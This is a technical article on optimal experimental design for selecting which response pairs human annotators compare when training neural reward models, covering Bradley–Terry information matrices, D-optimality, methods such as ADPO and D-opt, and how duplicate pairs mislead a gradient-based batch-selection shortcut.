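# Optimal design of preference queries in the last-layer embedding space of neural reward models

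## Reward models, human comparisons and optimal design

Optimal design of preference queries is the problem of choosing which pairs of responses to show to human judges, so that a reward model learns as much as possible from a limited number of comparisons. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a number meant to predict how well people would like that response. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which an algorithm adjusts the language model toward responses with high scores. Optimal design is a much older branch of statistics concerned with planning measurements. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) trace it, in the survey *Optimal experimental design*, to agricultural experiments of the early twentieth century. The classical formulas of optimal design apply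 almost unchanged to the last layer of the reward model, where the score is a linear function of a vector of features.

### What a reward model is for

Reinforcement learning requires a reward, and ordinary text comes without one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that is missing only the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but there is no comparable rule for scoring helpfulness, so developers have to learn the reward from records of human judgement.

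Those records are mostly comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People tend to find this easier than grading each response and to do it more reliably.

In the usual construction, which Lambert sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a pretrained language model (the backbone) turns the text into vectors called hidden states, and a small linear layer turns the hidden state at the last token into a single score. Some teams train the backbone along with that layer. Others freeze it and train a smaller network on its output. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took the second route when they applied optimal design to reward models: they trained a network with three hidden layers on embeddings, the vectors that a language model had already produced for each prompt and response. Either way the reward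 model has a head, which is the final linear layer, and a body, which is every trainable layer below it. Let φ(x, y) be the vector of d numbers that enters the head for prompt x and response y, and let β be the head's vector of weights. The score is then

r(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀβ,

a weighted sum of the d last-layer features. (The raised T marks a transpose, so uᵀv is the inner product of u and v.)

Responses cost very little to generate, but human judgements of them are expensive. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of human data costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Teams can expect to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. Stockpiling labels also works poorly, because labels help most when the responses come from the model in training or a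 closely related one.

The number of possible comparisons is very large. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, 500 prompts with ten responses each gave 22,500 pairs of responses to the same prompt. Including comparisons between responses to different prompts raises the count to about 25 million, with each pair counted in both orders. Shen and colleagues obtained labels for between 125 and 1,000 pairs per round.

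### The Bradley–Terry model on feature differences

To learn scores from comparisons one needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength γᵢ, and it beats item j with probability γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). With uᵢ = log γᵢ this becomes

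P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

is the logistic function. Equal items win half the time each; a gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every u changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the scores.

The classical version of the model estimates a separate strength for every item, which takes many comparisons per item. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this suits reward modelling poorly. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, had 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 for each model. A reward-modelling dataset typically has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Separate strengths could not be estimated reliably from such data, and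 they would be useless for scoring a new response. Sports statisticians face the same problem with a new team, and they solve it by predicting the team's strength from measurable attributes. Springall worked out the linear version of this approach in 1973.

In a reward model the last-layer features serve as the attributes. Write z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂) for the feature difference of a pair. Subtracting one score from the other gives zᵀβ, and so

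P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(zᵀβ).

If the features stay fixed, this is logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, with z as the input and β as the unknown. Unlike ordinary logistic regression, it has no intercept, because an intercept would favor whichever response came first. To see this, suppose the probability p were σ(a + zᵀβ) for some constant a. Swapping the two responses turns z into −z and must turn p into 1 − p. The formula gives σ(a − zᵀβ) for the swapped pair, but 1 − p equals σ(−a − zᵀβ), and the two agree only when a = 0. A constant added to the score also has no effect, since it cancels in the subtraction, so Shen and colleagues leave it out of the head.

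This model simplifies how people judge. Sun and colleagues show that it follows if each response has a definite true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to that value, and the difference between the biases on two responses has a logistic distribution. Fang and colleagues note that the model cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, because no assignment of scores fits them. The derivation below ignores such cycles and also assumes that the true reward is exactly linear in the features, an assumption called realizability.

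### The information in a comparison

Suppose annotators have judged n pairs, and let hᵢ be 1 if the first response won comparison i and 0 if it lost. With pᵢ = σ(zᵢᵀβ), the log-likelihood of the labels is

ℓ(β) = Σ [hᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

and the maximum-likelihood estimate β̂ is the weight vector that makes it largest. The derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so the first derivative of ℓ works out to

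∇ℓ(β) = Σ (hᵢ − pᵢ)zᵢ,

and the second to

∇²ℓ(β) = −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Fisher information is the expected value of the second derivative with its sign reversed. It measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends around its peak: a sharp peak leaves little doubt about β, a flat one leaves a lot. Here the labels hᵢ have dropped out of the second derivative, so taking the expectation changes nothing, and the information matrix is

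M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Huan and colleagues start from a different definition, the expected product of the gradient with itself, and reach the same result because the expected value of (hᵢ − pᵢ)² is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Because the labels do not appear in this result, one can plan comparisons by computing, for a given value of β, what each would contribute before anybody has made it.

Each comparison contributes the product of a matrix, zzᵀ, and a scalar, p(1 − p). The matrix depends on the direction and size of the feature difference z. A comparison is informative only about the combination of weights along its own z, and doubling the length of z quadruples the matrix. The scalar is the variance of the outcome. It is largest, at 0.25, when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.0475 when p = 0.95, so for the same z, a near-certain comparison provides about a fifth as much information as an even one. Shen and colleagues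 compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player.

Questions with even odds are the most informative in the simplest testing models, where only item difficulty varies, and Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* begins with such a case. When questions vary in their feature differences z, those with even odds are not always the most informative, because a longer z along β increases zzᵀ but also makes the outcome more predictable, which reduces its variance. With two features and true weights β = (1, 0), a pair with z = (1, 0) has p = 0.73 and contributes 0.20 to the information about the first weight. At z = (3, 0), p rises to 0.95, yet the contribution doubles to 0.41 because the ninefold gain in zzᵀ outweighs the loss in variance. At z = (6, 0), the outcome is nearly certain and the contribution drops to 0.09.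 The contribution along this direction peaks near p = 0.92. A pair with z = (0, 1) has even odds and contributes 0.25, all of it about the second weight.

When the number of comparisons is large, β̂ is approximately normal around the true β with covariance M⁻¹, the inverse of the information matrix, so the diagonal of M⁻¹ holds the variances of the individual estimated weights. Users of a reward model usually care more about the predicted gap in reward between two responses. For a pair with feature difference z, the predicted gap is zᵀβ̂, with variance zᵀM⁻¹z and standard error √(zᵀM⁻¹z). Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build their confidence intervals from this standard error, multiplied by a constant and a slowly growing logarithmic term.

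In the two-feature example, 100 labels on (3, 0) and 100 on (0, 1) give M diagonal entries of 40.7 and 25, so the diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are 0.025 and 0.04. A new pair with z = (1, 1) has a true gap of 1, which the model would predict with a standard error of about 0.25. The true gap corresponds to a probability of 73%, and one standard error either side of it gives a range of 68% to 78%.

### Design criteria

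A design is a choice of comparisons, and each design has its own M. Matrices have no natural ranking from best to worst, so comparing designs requires reducing M to a single number. The ways of doing this are named with letters, a convention that the statistician Jack Kiefer began in 1958.

D-optimality picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of M. The values of β that remain plausible after labelling form an ellipsoid around β̂ with volume proportional to 1/√det M, so a D-optimal design makes this ellipsoid as small as possible. A-optimality minimises the trace of M⁻¹, and therefore the average variance of the estimated weights. G-optimality minimises the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z over a chosen set of pairs, which is the largest variance of a predicted reward gap in that set.

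The determinant is larger when the labels cover different directions. If all 200 labels in the example went to (3, 0), the second weight would remain unknown and det M would be zero. A split of 150 to 50 gives 762, and an even split gives 1,016, the most that these two pairs allow. The efficiency of one design relative to another is the d-th root of the ratio of their determinants. For the 150 to 50 split relative to the even split, this is √(762/1,016), or 87%. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, explain that a design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many trials for the same precision. At 87%, the 150 to 50 split needs about 15% more labels than the even split.

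Shen and colleagues chose D-optimality because it avoids the matrix inversion in the A-criterion and, unlike the G-criterion, does not require the user to specify in advance the pairs whose predictions matter. It also suits learned features because its ranking of designs does not depend on their units. Replacing φ with Aφ, for any invertible matrix A, multiplies the determinant of every design by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. With fewer than d comparisons, however, the determinant of M is zero for every design. A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to M, which is equivalent to placing a normal prior on β.

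Zhao and Jun object to the D- and G-criteria on other grounds. Both criteria depend only on the width of the confidence interval for a reward gap, not on its location. If the whole interval is above zero, the model already ranks that pair correctly, and more labels there won't improve the ranking, however wide the interval is. Labels are more useful for a pair whose interval contains zero, even if that interval is narrower. Zhao and Jun's own criterion divides the width by the size of the gap. Their objection is strong when the goal is to order responses correctly, but weaker when the sizes of the gaps also matter.

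### The unknown p and the query loop

In linear regression with constant noise, the information matrix depends only on the inputs, so one can choose the entire design in advance. In logistic regression, the matrix also depends on β, the parameter the labels are used to estimate, through the factor p(1 − p). In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues identify this dependence as the main obstacle in the field and judge the existing remedies to be partial. One can design for a single guess at β, which gives a locally optimal design, average the criterion over a prior distribution for β, or work in stages and revise the guess after each.

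The third remedy, used by Shen and colleagues, is to replace p with the current reward model's estimate p̂ for each candidate pair. This adds little work because reward modelling already proceeds in stages. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred when annotators are in fact evenly divided, the computed information is too low by a factor of about five, and the pair will probably not be shown to annotators. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a mistake wastes labels but doesn't make them misleading, because the likelihood is valid whichever pairs are chosen.

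The procedure then runs as a loop. It begins with a small labelled set and a reward model trained on it. In each round the developers

1. draw prompts, generate responses and form a pool of candidate pairs;
2. compute z and p̂ for every candidate with the current reward model, and select the batch with the best value of the criterion;
3. send that batch to annotators and add the answers to the labelled set;
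4. retrain the reward model on everything collected so far, and return to the first step with a new pool.

Shen and colleagues used pools of 20,000 candidates, with existing reward models in place of human annotators. Retraining their small network on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, and smaller batches with more frequent retraining gave better results, at least for the D-optimal rules. Human annotators take far longer to label a batch than the network takes to train, so with human labels the fourth step, retraining, adds almost no time.

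Theory and practice also differ at the fourth step. Every formula above treats z as given and β as the only unknown. Shen and colleagues state this assumption when they derive the information matrix, but once the labels are in, they train the body and the head together. Training the body changes φ, and with it the z of every pair, including pairs that annotators judged in earlier rounds. The old labels are still good data, but the matrix M used to choose those pairs was a sum over the old feature differences, and it measured the error in a β that applied to the old features.

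## Where the feature vector comes from

How much the features φ change during retraining depends on which layers the developers train. They can fine-tune the backbone, train a small network on its output, or freeze everything below the head, which keeps φ fixed. Some teams have no separate reward model and take φ from the language model they are using the preference labels to improve. These choices also determine the number of features d, which ranges from 2 to 4,096 in recent papers.

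### A frozen backbone with a linear head

In the simplest construction, a pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into a vector once, and only β is left to train. Zhao and Jun do this with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Training is then logistic regression, and the information matrix from the previous section is exact if the true reward is linear in the embedding.

Zhao and Jun freeze the backbone because fine-tuning can distort pretrained features, and their bounds on the number of labels would then no longer hold. But freezing makes the method more dependent on realizability, the assumption that the true reward is linear in the embedding. A model trained to predict text may not represent helpfulness as a single direction in its embedding space, and a linear head cannot correct for that. Shen and colleagues conjecture that embeddings from large models are already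 close to linear features, which would explain why last-layer designs work, but they do not test this directly.

A frozen φ may still have been shaped by preference labels. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine human labels with cheaper labels from language models, whose judgements can differ systematically from people's. They start with frozen embeddings from Qwen3, an open model family, and reduce them to two-dimensional representations, one for the human reward and one for the judge's departures from it. They learn these reductions from 8,575 earlier comparisons, then hold them fixed while choosing new comparisons.

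### A small network on frozen embeddings

Shen and colleagues train a small network F, with 64 units in each hidden layer, on frozen embeddings Ψ. The score is F(Ψ)ᵀβ, so φ = F(Ψ) and d = 64. When choosing a batch, they treat F(Ψ) as a fixed feature vector. They describe this as a heuristic borrowed from Bayesian last-layer models and from work on image classifiers.

The extra layers weaken the realizability assumption, because the reward only has to be linear in some set of 64 functions of the embedding that the network can learn, not in the embedding itself. However, the network has to learn those functions from the same scarce comparisons, so in the first rounds φ still depends heavily on the random starting weights. The network also can't recover anything the embedding leaves out, and Shen and colleagues list this dependence on a good embedding as a limitation. The width seems to matter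 less, since going from 64 units to 128 made little difference to their results.

### A fine-tuned reward model

Developers usually train a reward model's backbone along with its head. They either update all of the backbone's weights or freeze most of them and train the top layers or small added matrices. The feature vector φ typically has thousands of entries. Because φ is trained together with the head, this approach is the most likely to make the reward nearly linear in φ. It also allows φ to change the most between the choice of a batch and the final fit.

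Selection also takes more compute when the backbone is fine-tuned. With a frozen backbone, the data has to be embedded only once. Shen and colleagues had 40,000 training prompts with ten responses each, or 400,000 embeddings to compute and store. With a fine-tuned backbone, the 500 prompts in each of their rounds would need 5,000 new forward passes for the candidates alone, plus more for the pairs that annotators had already judged. The alternative is to select with features from an older version of the model.

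The information matrix covers only the d head weights, although training may update billions of others. Some designs use gradient features instead of φ, with one entry for every trainable weight.

### The last layer of the policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model and trains the language model itself on comparisons. In this role the language model is the policy, π, and π(y | x) is the probability that it produces response y to prompt x. DPO starts from the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from a reference policy π₀. For that policy,

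r(x, y) = τ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry model gives preference probabilities in terms of π alone.

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a D-optimal design for this setting and call the resulting algorithm ADPO. They assume that every policy is log-linear,

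π(y | x) ∝ exp(φ(x, y)ᵀθ),

with a fixed feature vector φ and a weight vector θ that takes the place of β. The log of π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x) is then zᵀθ, and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(τ(zᵀθ − b)), where b = log[π₀(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)].

The offset b is a known number, computed from the reference policy. The model is therefore logistic regression again, with information matrix

M = τ² Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

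The offset affects M only through p. A pair has even odds when the policy favours one response over the other exactly as much as the reference policy does. This is true of every pair before training, so at that point only z distinguishes the candidates.

Even with every lower layer frozen, a real language model does not satisfy the log-linear assumption that Kveton and colleagues make. It is log-linear only one token at a time, because its last layer scores each possible next token by an inner product with the hidden state. The probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities, each with its own normalising constant. These constants depend on the weights and on the text so far, so they do not cancel between two different responses. By contrast, a reward model with a frozen body and a linear head is exactly linear.

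ADPO starts with a matrix H = γI, where γ is a small positive constant, and then repeats four steps until it has used its budget of n labels:

1. fit θ̂ by DPO to the labels collected so far;
2. compute v = τ√(p̂(1 − p̂)) z for every unlabelled pair;
3. choose the pair with the largest vᵀH⁻¹v, which is also the pair that increases det H the most;
4. obtain its label and add vvᵀ to H.

DPO then trains the policy on the n chosen pairs. To save time in their experiments, Kveton and colleagues refit θ̂ only when the number of rounds reached a power of two, and they searched a random 256 of the remaining pairs. For data that already has labels, a variant called ADPO+ estimates θ once from all the labels and picks a subset that takes less compute to train on. In the language-model experiments, φ was the last-hidden-layer embedding of the joined prompt and response, with d = 4,096. ADPO was among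 the best three of five methods in these experiments at the larger sample sizes.

Kveton and colleagues need one unusual assumption for their error bound because ADPO collects at most one label per pair. A labeled pair cannot be chosen again, even if it is still the most informative one. They therefore assume that the data are diverse, meaning that there is a constant κ such that, in every round, no pair in the dataset has a value of vᵀH⁻¹v more than κ times that of the chosen pair. If pairs could be labeled repeatedly, κ would be 1. They do not derive an upper limit for κ when repeats are not allowed.

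The assumption can fail when one pair has z = (0, 1) and all the others have z = (1, 0). With γ = τ = 1 and even odds throughout, the first pair has vᵀH⁻¹v = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 after its single label. After 1,000 labels on the other pairs, their value is 0.25/251, or about 0.001, so κ must be at least 200. Labels on the other pairs don't reduce the uncertainty about the second weight, so κ keeps growing in proportion to the number of those labels.

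Under these assumptions, and with z, b and θ all at most 1 in size, the largest error in τzᵀθ̂ over all pairs in the dataset is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Õ(d√(log(1/δ)/n)),

or Õ(d/√n) for fixed δ. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. The error is measured against the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited comparisons, and the proof takes the labels to follow that policy's own preference probabilities. It splits the error into two factors. One is the distance between θ̂ and the ideal θ, measured in units of the information matrix, which is of order √d. The other is the standard error of a single pair, which is at most of order √(κd/n). Their product is d√(κ/n), so in the example above, where κ grows with n, the bound never shrinks. Even with κ = 1, it is uninformative at the size of the language-model experiments: for d = 4,096 and n = 1,000, d/√n is about 130, but vectors of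 length at most 1 already limit the error to 2τ.

One can also train the policy and keep φ fixed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, update a policy over three rounds of comparisons but compute all features with a frozen copy of the starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. As comparisons accumulate, they update a matrix V = λI + Σ zzᵀ, which omits the factor p(1 − p). Their method, DEPO, uses √(zᵀV⁻¹z) as a bonus in the training objective to encourage responses unlike those in past comparisons. It does not use this quantity to choose which pairs to label. Freezing the features keeps the terms of V consistent with each other, but the bonus then measures novelty in the starting model's representation, however much the policy has changed.

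### Final token or average

A language model produces a hidden state for every token, but the design needs one vector per response. Reward models normally use the final token's state because it is the only one that depends on the entire response. This makes sense if the backbone is trainable, because training can put the information the head needs into that state. In a frozen model, the final state is suited only to predicting the next token, which after a complete answer is often an end marker, whatever the answer was. Mean pooling, which averages the states of all response tokens, retains some information from every part of the response.

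Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compared averaging the hidden states with using the state at a single token. Their task was to find a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem among thousands of sampled responses while checking as few as possible. Their method, RepExp, repeatedly picks the response whose vector h has the largest hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is λI plus the sum of hhᵀ over the responses already picked. Averaging was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the final or penultimate token. Zhang and colleagues adopted averaging from this work.

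The result is good evidence for averaging when the backbone is frozen. It provides little evidence about fine-tuned reward models, and the experiment used neither human preferences nor feature differences. RepExp almost always helped stronger backbones, but weak ones such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 gained nothing or did worse than with random selection.

### Differences, scale and length

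Subtraction removes whatever the two responses' embeddings have in common. If φ(x, y) = a(x) + c(x, y), where a(x) encodes the prompt, then z = c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂). Much of an embedding describes the topic, so z can be far shorter than either embedding. For example, two vectors of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by a vector of length 2. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore provides no information about directions of φ that encode only the prompt. Comparisons across prompts do, but they make sense only if rewards for all prompts are on the same scale.

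Zhao and Jun's theory allows any pair features that change sign when the responses swap places, a wider class than differences. But a reward model has to give each response its own score, and of these features, only differences do so for every choice of β.

RepExp (Tuyls et al.) and DEPO (Zhang et al.) both subtract from each response's vector the mean over responses to the same prompt. This removes the shared topic in RepExp, which works with single responses. It has no effect in DEPO, because the same mean is subtracted from both vectors and cancels in their difference z.

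The units of the features do not affect the ranking of designs by det M unless one adds a ridge term λI. Suppose λ = 1 and a typical z has length 0.1, which can easily happen after dividing all features by a constant so that the longest difference has length 1. One label then adds at most 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 to the information along z, so it takes at least 400 labels in the same direction to match the ridge. If the features are multiplied by 10, four labels can be enough. Features with large numerical values also dominate the choice, even if they are unrelated to the reward. Scaling every z to length 1 prevents this, but it also removes the difference in length between a pair of near-duplicates and a pair of very different responses.

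Response length affects the feature vector because the vector is an average over tokens. If hidden states fluctuated independently from token to token, the average over 25 tokens would fluctuate four times as much as the average over 400. Short responses would then tend to have longer feature differences and look more informative. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring tokens are far from independent. Length also matters when responses share text. Suppose two responses share their first 50 tokens, with mean hidden state m, and run to 100 and 200 tokens. The shared opening contributes 0.5m to one average and 0.25m to the other, so it leaves 0.25m in the difference z. A design can therefore use labels to learn about length when the developers care about content.

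Bad text can also produce unusual vectors. RepExp failed to help when Tuyls and colleagues sampled responses at high temperature, which makes the output more random. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel in the representation space but were no more likely to be correct. A determinant criterion has the same weakness because it also favors unusual vectors.

### More features than labels

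Each comparison adds a rank-one matrix to M, so with d = 4,096 and 1,000 labels, at least 3,096 of M's eigenvalues are zero and its determinant is zero. Fitting β without a penalty also fails if the 1,000 feature differences are linearly independent, because some β then predicts every label correctly and scaling it up always increases the likelihood. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and as β grows, the fitted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the factor p̂(1 − p̂) approaches 0.

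A ridge term fixes both problems and discards no features. Kveton and colleagues, Tuyls and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all use one, and Shen and colleagues use one in a variant of their method. The 3,096 empty directions then contribute the same factor, λ³⁰⁹⁶, to the determinant of every design of rank 1,000, so the other 1,000 eigenvalues determine the ranking. But the model's estimates in the empty directions come entirely from the prior. The criterion also loses some of its usefulness in high dimensions. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are nearly orthogonal, and for orthogonal differences the determinant is a product of separate terms, one per pair. Choosing a varied set then amounts to choosing long differences with uncertain outcomes one at a time. This problem is less severe for real embeddings, which overlap more than random vectors do.

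Random projection multiplies φ by a fixed random matrix with fewer rows than columns. Tuyls et al. and Zhang et al. project down to 512 features with a sparse matrix, whose entries are mostly zeros. Going from 4,096 features to 512 cuts the computation for each update of the inverse matrix by a factor of 64. The matrix is chosen without labels or data, so the projection discards 3,584 directions regardless of their importance, but it roughly preserves lengths. For a dense Gaussian projection to 512 features, the typical error in squared length is about 6%.

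Projection distorts reward gaps more. If z has length 1, β has length 10 and the true gap zᵀβ is 0.3, projecting both vectors gives a gap with a typical error of 0.44, which is enough to reverse the preference. Refitting the head on the projected features can reduce this error, especially if the differences lie in a few directions. RepExp and DEPO use the projection only to measure novelty, and the language model keeps all its features. A reward model that scored responses from the projected features would be more exposed to this error. Even after projection to 512 features, M cannot have full rank with fewer than 512 labels, so both methods keep the ridge term.

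Principal components are the directions in which the data vary most. Keeping only the first few preserves as much variance as any linear reduction to that size can, but it discards low-variance directions even if people care about them a great deal. It is better to compute the components from z than from φ, because variation between prompts would take up many of the leading components of φ. It is unclear how few components would be enough. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten largest of 512 eigenvalues made up between 59% and 69% of the total for their collected pairs, which suggests strong concentration. They also report an effective dimension, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) with Σ = Σₛ zₛzₛᵀ, of 73% to 81% of the full dimension. These figures are incompatible, because if ten eigenvalues make up 59% of the total, the effective dimension cannot exceed about 28, or 6% of 512.

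Labels can guide the reduction instead. Du and colleagues' two-dimensional representations make M easy to estimate from a few dozen labels, but new labels do not correct errors in a learned representation. For the part of the representation that describes the judge's bias, they show that the expected loss is approximately Φ/n + C/m, where n is the number of new judge labels, m is the number of earlier examples used to learn the representation, and Φ and C depend on the design. In a simulation with n = 960, their design did worse than a simpler one when m was small, about equally well at m = n, and better at m = 2n.

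The narrow hidden layer of Shen and colleagues also learns its reduction from labels, but relearns it every round. With 64 features, even their smallest batch of 125 comparisons can give M full rank. If two kinds of response differ in a way that has not yet affected any label, the network may map them to nearly the same φ. Their z and the computed information are then close to zero, so the design will skip the comparisons that could have shown that the difference matters.

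## Selecting comparisons from the last-layer information matrix

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, the published version of *Reviving The Classics*, turn the information matrix into a complete rule for choosing which pairs to label. They call it D-opt. Each round starts with a small network F and head weights β̂, both trained on the labels so far, and with a pool of candidate pairs whose embeddings Ψ a frozen language model has already computed. The developers then

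1. pass every candidate response through F to get φ = F(Ψ), and subtract to get z for each pair;
2. compute p̂ = σ(zᵀβ̂) for each pair;
3. search for the batch C, of a fixed size, with the largest score S(C) = det Σ p̂(1 − p̂)zzᵀ, where the sum runs over the pairs in C;
4. send C to the annotators;
5. add the answers to the earlier labels and retrain F and β together.

The first two steps take very little time because F is small. The third step is hard because the score is for the whole batch and can't be split into separate scores for each pair.

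Let a pool contain the pairs a = (2, 0), b = (2, 0), c = (0, 1) and e = (1, 1), each with two features and even odds, and suppose the budget allows two labels. Taking a and b gives an information matrix with determinant zero, because neither pair carries information about the second weight. Taking c and e gives a determinant of 0.0625. The other four batches, which combine a or b with c or e, all give 0.25. The value of a therefore depends on whether the batch already contains b.

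### Earlier labels and the ridge term

D-opt scores each batch without accounting for previously labelled pairs. The past-aware version, PA D-opt, instead maximises det(M_past + M_C), where M_C is the information matrix of the new batch and M_past is that of all pairs labelled so far.

This can change which comparisons are chosen. Suppose annotators have already judged ten pairs with z = (2, 0) at even odds, so that M_past has 10 as its first diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Choosing c and e then gives a determinant of 5.06, while choosing a with either c or e gives 2.75. Plain D-opt would still use half its comparisons on the first weight, which the earlier labels have already estimated precisely. The difference should matter most for small batches, since a large batch covers many directions anyway. After retraining F, the developers also have to recompute z for the earlier pairs.

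The ridge version adds a multiple of the identity matrix and maximises det(M_C + I/σ²). In Bayesian terms, the added term comes from a normal prior on β with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. The log of the posterior is then the log-likelihood minus |β|²/(2σ²), plus a constant, and its negative second derivative is M + I/σ². Laplace's approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there, so its covariance is (M + I/σ²)⁻¹. The entropy of a normal distribution, a measure of its overall uncertainty, is a constant minus half the log-determinant of the inverse covariance. Maximising the determinant therefore picks the batch that should leave the least uncertainty about β. Past labels can be included by adding M_past to I/σ².

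For one extra comparison the calculation is short. If Σ is the current covariance, the log-determinant rises by

log(1 + p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀΣz),

which is the formula Stanford's course gives for D-optimal selection with linear preferences. Half of this is the predicted drop in entropy.

The predicted drop in entropy can be far too large in the first rounds. With σ² = 100, pair a has p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀΣz = 0.25 × 4 × 100 = 100, which implies a drop of 3.3 bits. But a yes-or-no answer can reduce the entropy by at most one bit on average. With a wide prior, the logistic curve bends too much across the plausible values of β for one curvature to describe it. The resulting ranking may still be useful, but the predicted gains are a poor guide to how many labels the developers will need.

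### The gradient shortcut

There are about 10³²⁸ ways to choose 125 pairs from a pool of 20,000, so nobody can score them all. Shen and colleagues borrow a shortcut from work on data summaries and robustness. They give each candidate a weight wᵢ, equal to 1 if the pair is in the batch and 0 if it is not, and write

M(w) = Σ wᵢp̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum now runs over the whole pool. Then they let the weights take any value and expand the score to first order around the point where every weight is 1:

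S(w) ≈ S(1) − Σ (1 − wᵢ) ∂S/∂wᵢ.

The derivatives are computed once, at w = 1. Only the terms wᵢ ∂S/∂wᵢ depend on which pairs are selected, so the best batch under this approximation consists of the pairs with the largest derivatives.

To find the derivatives, take S to be the log-determinant. The derivative of log det M is tr(M⁻¹ ∂M/∂wᵢ), and ∂M/∂wᵢ is p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ. This gives

∂ log det M/∂wᵢ = p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ,

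with M the information matrix of the entire pool. The right-hand side is the leverage of pair i, the share of the pool's information that it supplies. Shen and colleagues differentiate the determinant itself, which multiplies every derivative by det M and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the past-aware and ridge versions, M also includes M_past or I/σ².

Without those additions, the leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d, so a pool of 20,000 pairs with 64 features has an average leverage of 0.0032. Computing all the leverages takes one matrix inversion, plus a short calculation for each pair. Shen and colleagues suggest that D-opt is fast enough to choose pairs while a user waits.

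The weakness is the choice of expansion point. A first-order expansion is accurate near its starting point, which here is a batch containing the whole pool. Even the largest batch in the experiments, 1,000 pairs out of 20,000, is far from that point, because 95% of the weights move from 1 to 0.

### How duplicates mislead the shortcut

In the pool of four, the information matrix has diagonal entries 9/4 and 2/4, with 1/4 off the diagonal. The leverages are 8/17 for a and b, and 9/17 for c and e. The shortcut selects c and e, whose information matrix has determinant 0.0625, while a and c would give 0.25. The efficiency of the chosen batch is √(0.0625/0.25), or 50%, so a design built this way needs twice as many labels for the same precision.

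This happens because duplicates split their leverage. If b were not in the pool, a would have a leverage of 8/9, c and e would have 5/9 each, and the shortcut would choose correctly. In general, suppose the pool contains k copies of a pair. Let M₀ be the information matrix from the other pairs, and let q = p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀM₀⁻¹z. Each copy then has leverage q/(1 + kq), which is always below 1/k. For a, q is 8, so the leverage falls from 8/9 with one copy to 8/17 with two and 8/25 with three. Twenty copies of an indispensable comparison would each have a leverage below 0.05, and the shortcut might leave out all of them.

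Removing a pair with leverage h multiplies the determinant by 1 − h. Removing b therefore leaves 9/17 of the determinant, a small loss while a remains. But a then has a leverage of 8/9, so removing it as well leaves only 1/9 of what remained. The shortcut's error comes from using the old leverage of 8/17 for both removals.

Duplicates can also cause the opposite mistake. With two copies of (2, 0) and three of (0, 1), the leverages are 1/2 and 1/3. The shortcut selects both copies of (2, 0), so the determinant is zero.

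A pool of language-model responses usually contains few exact copies but many near-copies. Two responses that differ only in wording have almost the same φ, so comparing each of them with a third response gives almost the same z. Ten responses to one prompt form 45 pairs, but their feature differences span at most nine dimensions.

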